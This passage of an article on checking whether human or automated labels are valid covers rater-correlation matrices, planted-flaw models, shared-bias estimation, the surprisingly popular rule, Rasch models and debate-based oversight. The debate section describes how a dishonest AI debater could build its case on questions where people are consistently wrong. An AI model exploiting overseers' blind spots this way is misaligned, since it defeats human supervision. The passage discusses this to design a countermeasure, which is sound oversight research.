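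Chen and colleagues also describe an easier check on labels that a team already has. Simple predictors given only surface features of two competing answers matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would match about half. An automated judge could therefore match two-thirds of these votes without assessing the content of either answer. This doesn't show that the voters judged by appearance, because better answers may also look different.

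### Two properties, two methods

A multitrait-multimethod matrix shows whether raters can tell correctness from another property, such as fluency. To build one, a team measures both properties with two methods that are as different as possible.

Suppose crowdworkers rate 300 answers for correctness and fluency. Separately, a specialist checks every claim in the answers against sources and counts the errors, and a copy editor counts the language faults. The team reverses both counts so that higher numbers are better. The table gives the correlations, with the reliability of each measure in brackets.

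| | Correctness, crowd | Fluency, crowd | Correctness, specialist | Fluency, editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, crowd | (0.85) | | | |
| Fluency, crowd | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| Correctness, specialist | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.90) | |
| Fluency, editor | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.15 | (0.85) |

1. **Reliability.** All four figures in brackets are high. A team that looked only at the 0.85 for the crowd's correctness ratings would be satisfied.
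2. **Same property, different methods.** The crowd and the editor largely agree about fluency (0.65). The crowd and the specialist agree much less about correctness (0.35), and correcting for unreliability raises the figure only to 0.40.
3. **Different properties, same method.** The crowd's ratings of correctness and fluency correlate at 0.70. According to the specialist and the editor, the two properties are almost unrelated (0.15), so the crowd must be mixing them up.
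4. **Different properties, different methods.** The crowd's correctness ratings correlate more highly with the editor's fluency count (0.45) than with the specialist's check of correctness (0.35).

The crowdworkers' correctness ratings therefore seem to depend more on how well an answer reads than on whether it is right. With 300 answers, each of these correlations is uncertain by about 0.1, so the comparison in step 4 is only suggestive. The gap in step 3 is far too large to be due to chance.

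Stanford AIMS Lab lists Campbell and Fiske's three criteria for such a table. First, the correlation between two methods of measuring the same property should be well above zero. Second, it should be higher than either method's correlations with the other property. Third, the relation between the two properties should be similar whichever method is used. The crowd's correctness ratings weakly meet the first criterion and fail the other two.

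An error common to both methods, for instance from the same outdated encyclopedia, would raise the 0.35 without making anyone more accurate.

### Models with known behaviour

A team can also give a model a known flaw and see whether raters notice. It might instruct one copy of the model to ignore the leap-year rule for century years and leave another copy unchanged. If raters approve both copies' date programs equally often, they can't see the bug. With this method, the team doesn't have to plant errors by hand.

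*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* applies such a test to emotional support conversations, which have no answer key. The team made artificial models that behaved in set ways, then predicted how its scoring rubric would rank them. Thirteen of the 16 predictions were right. The team doesn't regard this or its other checks as a substitute for testing the same rubric with human raters.

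This approach covers only the flaws that someone thought to build in. A model built to show a flaw may also show it more plainly than an ordinary model would.

### Keeping shared bias as a possible explanation

Raters often give their labels one after another, and the team has to decide when to stop collecting them. JABER, the method by Yang and colleagues, jointly estimates the chance that a label is right and the chance that the reviewers share a bias. In the earlier example, a team was 70% sure of a label and thought there was a 30% chance that the reviewers shared a bias towards it. The label may be right or wrong, and the reviewers may or may not share the bias, so there are four possible explanations for their answers. The approval rates in the table are invented to fit the model.

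| Explanation | Probability at the start | Reviewers who would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, no bias | 49% | 80% |
| Right label, bias | 21% | 98% |
| Wrong label, no bias | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong label, bias | 9% | 80% |

If many reviewers answer and about 80% approve, either the label is right and there is no bias, or the label is wrong and there is bias. The odds stay at 49 to 9 in favor of the first case, which is why the team's confidence settled at 84%.

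The team might learn more from a new label by someone who hasn't seen the existing one. Suppose this person would give the same label 80% of the time if the existing label is right, but 35% of the time if it is wrong and the bias is present. A matching label then raises the team's confidence in the existing one from 84% to 93%, and a different label lowers it to 63%.

Yang and colleagues tested JABER on 40 factual claims, with language models as reviewers. Eight of the claims started with a wrong label, and the reviewers saw a background text that was sometimes misleading. JABER ended with no wrong labels. A version that assumed the reviews were independent ended with one, too small a difference to show that JABER is more accurate. A simple fixed rule also made no errors, but cost about 44% more.

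One claim said that *The Hobbit* did not come out on September 21, 1937. It did, but the background text gave September 22. A reviewer and a second model that supplied a new label both followed the text and accepted the false claim. JABER estimated a 76% chance that the new label was right, but still passed the claim to a model that hadn't seen the text and could look for its own evidence. That model labeled the claim correctly.

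JABER assumes that the bias stays the same while reviewers work on an item and that the team knows roughly how strong it is. When the team's estimates are wrong, JABER can stop too early. On a set of health questions, it underestimated the accuracy of new labels and left every question unresolved, although 80% of the new labels were correct.

Adding more reviews may also not help, however the team uses them. In a dataset of deliberately difficult comparisons, follow-up judges supported 68.8% of the right initial choices and 68.5% of the wrong ones. A team needs some reference answers to discover this, because the judges' support looks the same whether the initial choice was right or wrong.

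### When the minority is right

A majority vote fails when only a few raters know the crucial fact. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, suggest asking each person to answer and to predict how others will answer. Their rule then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outvoted. The correct answer, "no", therefore gets more votes than people predict on average.

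In the same way, 70 of 100 raters might approve the date program and predict that 90% of raters will. The 30 who found the bug might predict that 75% will approve. The average predicted approval is 85.5%, but actual approval is only 70%. "Incorrect" is therefore more popular than predicted, so the rule rejects the program.

Suppose that 90% of raters approve a program if it is right and 60% if it is wrong, so a majority approves either way. The raters know these figures but not whether the program is right, so their predictions of the approval rate will lie between 60% and 90%. Comparing these predictions with actual approval can show whether the program is right, because approval will be about 90%, above the predictions, if it is right and about 60%, below them, if it is wrong.

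Prelec and colleagues tried the rule on 490 yes/no questions about state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and whether skin lesions were malignant. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. On the general knowledge questions, people mostly predicted that others' answers would split almost evenly, so the rule could rarely overturn the majority.

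The rule needs a fairly large group, honest predictions and some raters who have the missing information. If nobody finds the bug, everyone approves and nothing is surprising. The rule can also fail if the raters who find the bug expect everyone else to find it too.

The surprisingly popular rule is even harder to apply to rankings. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) points out that the plain version of the rule would require people to predict the votes for every possible order. With five outputs, there are 120 possible orders.

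### When no reference answer exists

The most important labels are often for outputs that nobody knows how to check, such as a long, original research report. Known-answer items have to come from outputs that someone could check, and errors in those may be easier to catch.

The difference can be large. Suppose again that raters approve 80% of all outputs and 95% of the correct ones. If they approve 10% of the outputs known to be wrong, the correction puts the share of correct outputs at 82%. But if they approve 65% of the wrong outputs that nobody can check, the true share is 50%. The team would have no sign that its known-answer items were too easy.

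A team that looks for harder known-answer items by picking ones that models fail may also collect faulty answer keys, as with Humanity's Last Exam, and then count raters as wrong when they are right. Guo looked at ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. In its validation set, which has 50,000 images for testing classifiers, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. It is also not always clear which labels are faulty, since two separate efforts to relabel the validation set agreed on whether the official label was right for only 86% of images.

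Real errors that earlier raters missed and someone found later are a better source of difficult items. They resemble the errors that get past raters, though they leave out those nobody has found yet. Teams can also have raters judge predictions now and compare the labels with the outcomes later.

Some checks use only the ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted a Rasch model to ratings of hateful comments. The model explains each rating by how hateful the comment is, how extreme the question is, how strict the rater is and where each step on the answer scale lies. It puts human and automated raters on the same scale of strictness. It also shows whether the answer scale works as it should, with "strongly agree" requiring a more hateful comment than "agree". On a question about violence, the steps were out of order for nine language models, even though those models'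 ratings agreed well with one another (0.758).

A Rasch model can therefore reveal a faulty rating scale even when raters agree. But if all the raters misjudge a comment in the same way, their error becomes part of the model's estimate of how hateful the comment is.

Another approach, from research on debate, is to tolerate shared errors without finding them. Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which one model defends an answer, another criticises it, and people judge the small questions that decide the argument. If people are consistently wrong about some of those questions, a dishonest model can base its case on them.

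Researchers suggested in 2025 letting the critic overrule some of the human judgments. The method assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, say 2%, but nobody has to know which ones. The critic can overrule the human answer to any question, as long as it would overrule no more than 2% of all answers. With ideal debaters, the defender can then win only if its argument would hold up whichever 2% of questions people were wrong about.

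For example, if the case for a program's safety depends on one human judgment about one line of code, the critic overrules that judgment and wins. The defender needs support from so many different kinds of question that the critic can't overrule enough of them to win. No critic could list every question it would overrule, so the proposal uses a frozen copy of the critic to decide about each question as it comes up. Random sampling checks that the copy stays within its limit.

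The proposal is theoretical, and it faces several objections:

- **Which questions does the 2% refer to?** People may be wrong on 2% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may steer towards strange questions on which people are wrong much more often. The researchers raise this problem themselves.
- **Where does the 2% come from?** Without reference answers, nobody can measure it directly. One reply is that teams of experts with more time can provide better answers on a sample. Another is to raise the limit until the method stops producing useful work and then lower it slightly, but that sets the limit by what is practical and not by how often people are wrong.
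- **Can a truthful defender still win?** All the human judgments about one program are a tiny share of all possible questions. If the critic can choose what to overrule after it has seen the program, it might overrule everything relevant.
- **Can real models do this?** The frozen copy would need to have worked out much of its strategy in advance. Debaters with limited abilities may also protect only against errors that follow a pattern simple enough for them to describe.

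### What to state beside an agreement figure

A report on labels should include the following, or state that the team didn't measure it:

- who the raters were, how long they had, which tools they used, and whether they saw the model's explanation or a suggested label
- the false approval rate and the share of right outputs that raters rejected, with the number of different known-answer items behind each figure
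- where the known-answer items came from, and whether the same model produced them as produced the other outputs
- how often two raters approved the same wrong item, next to the figure expected from independent errors
- how many labels changed when another pool, or raters with more time, judged the same outputs
- how approval changed when someone edited only the correctness or only the style
- each rater's own label from before any discussion or majority vote
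- how many of the unanimous labels someone checked again, and by what method
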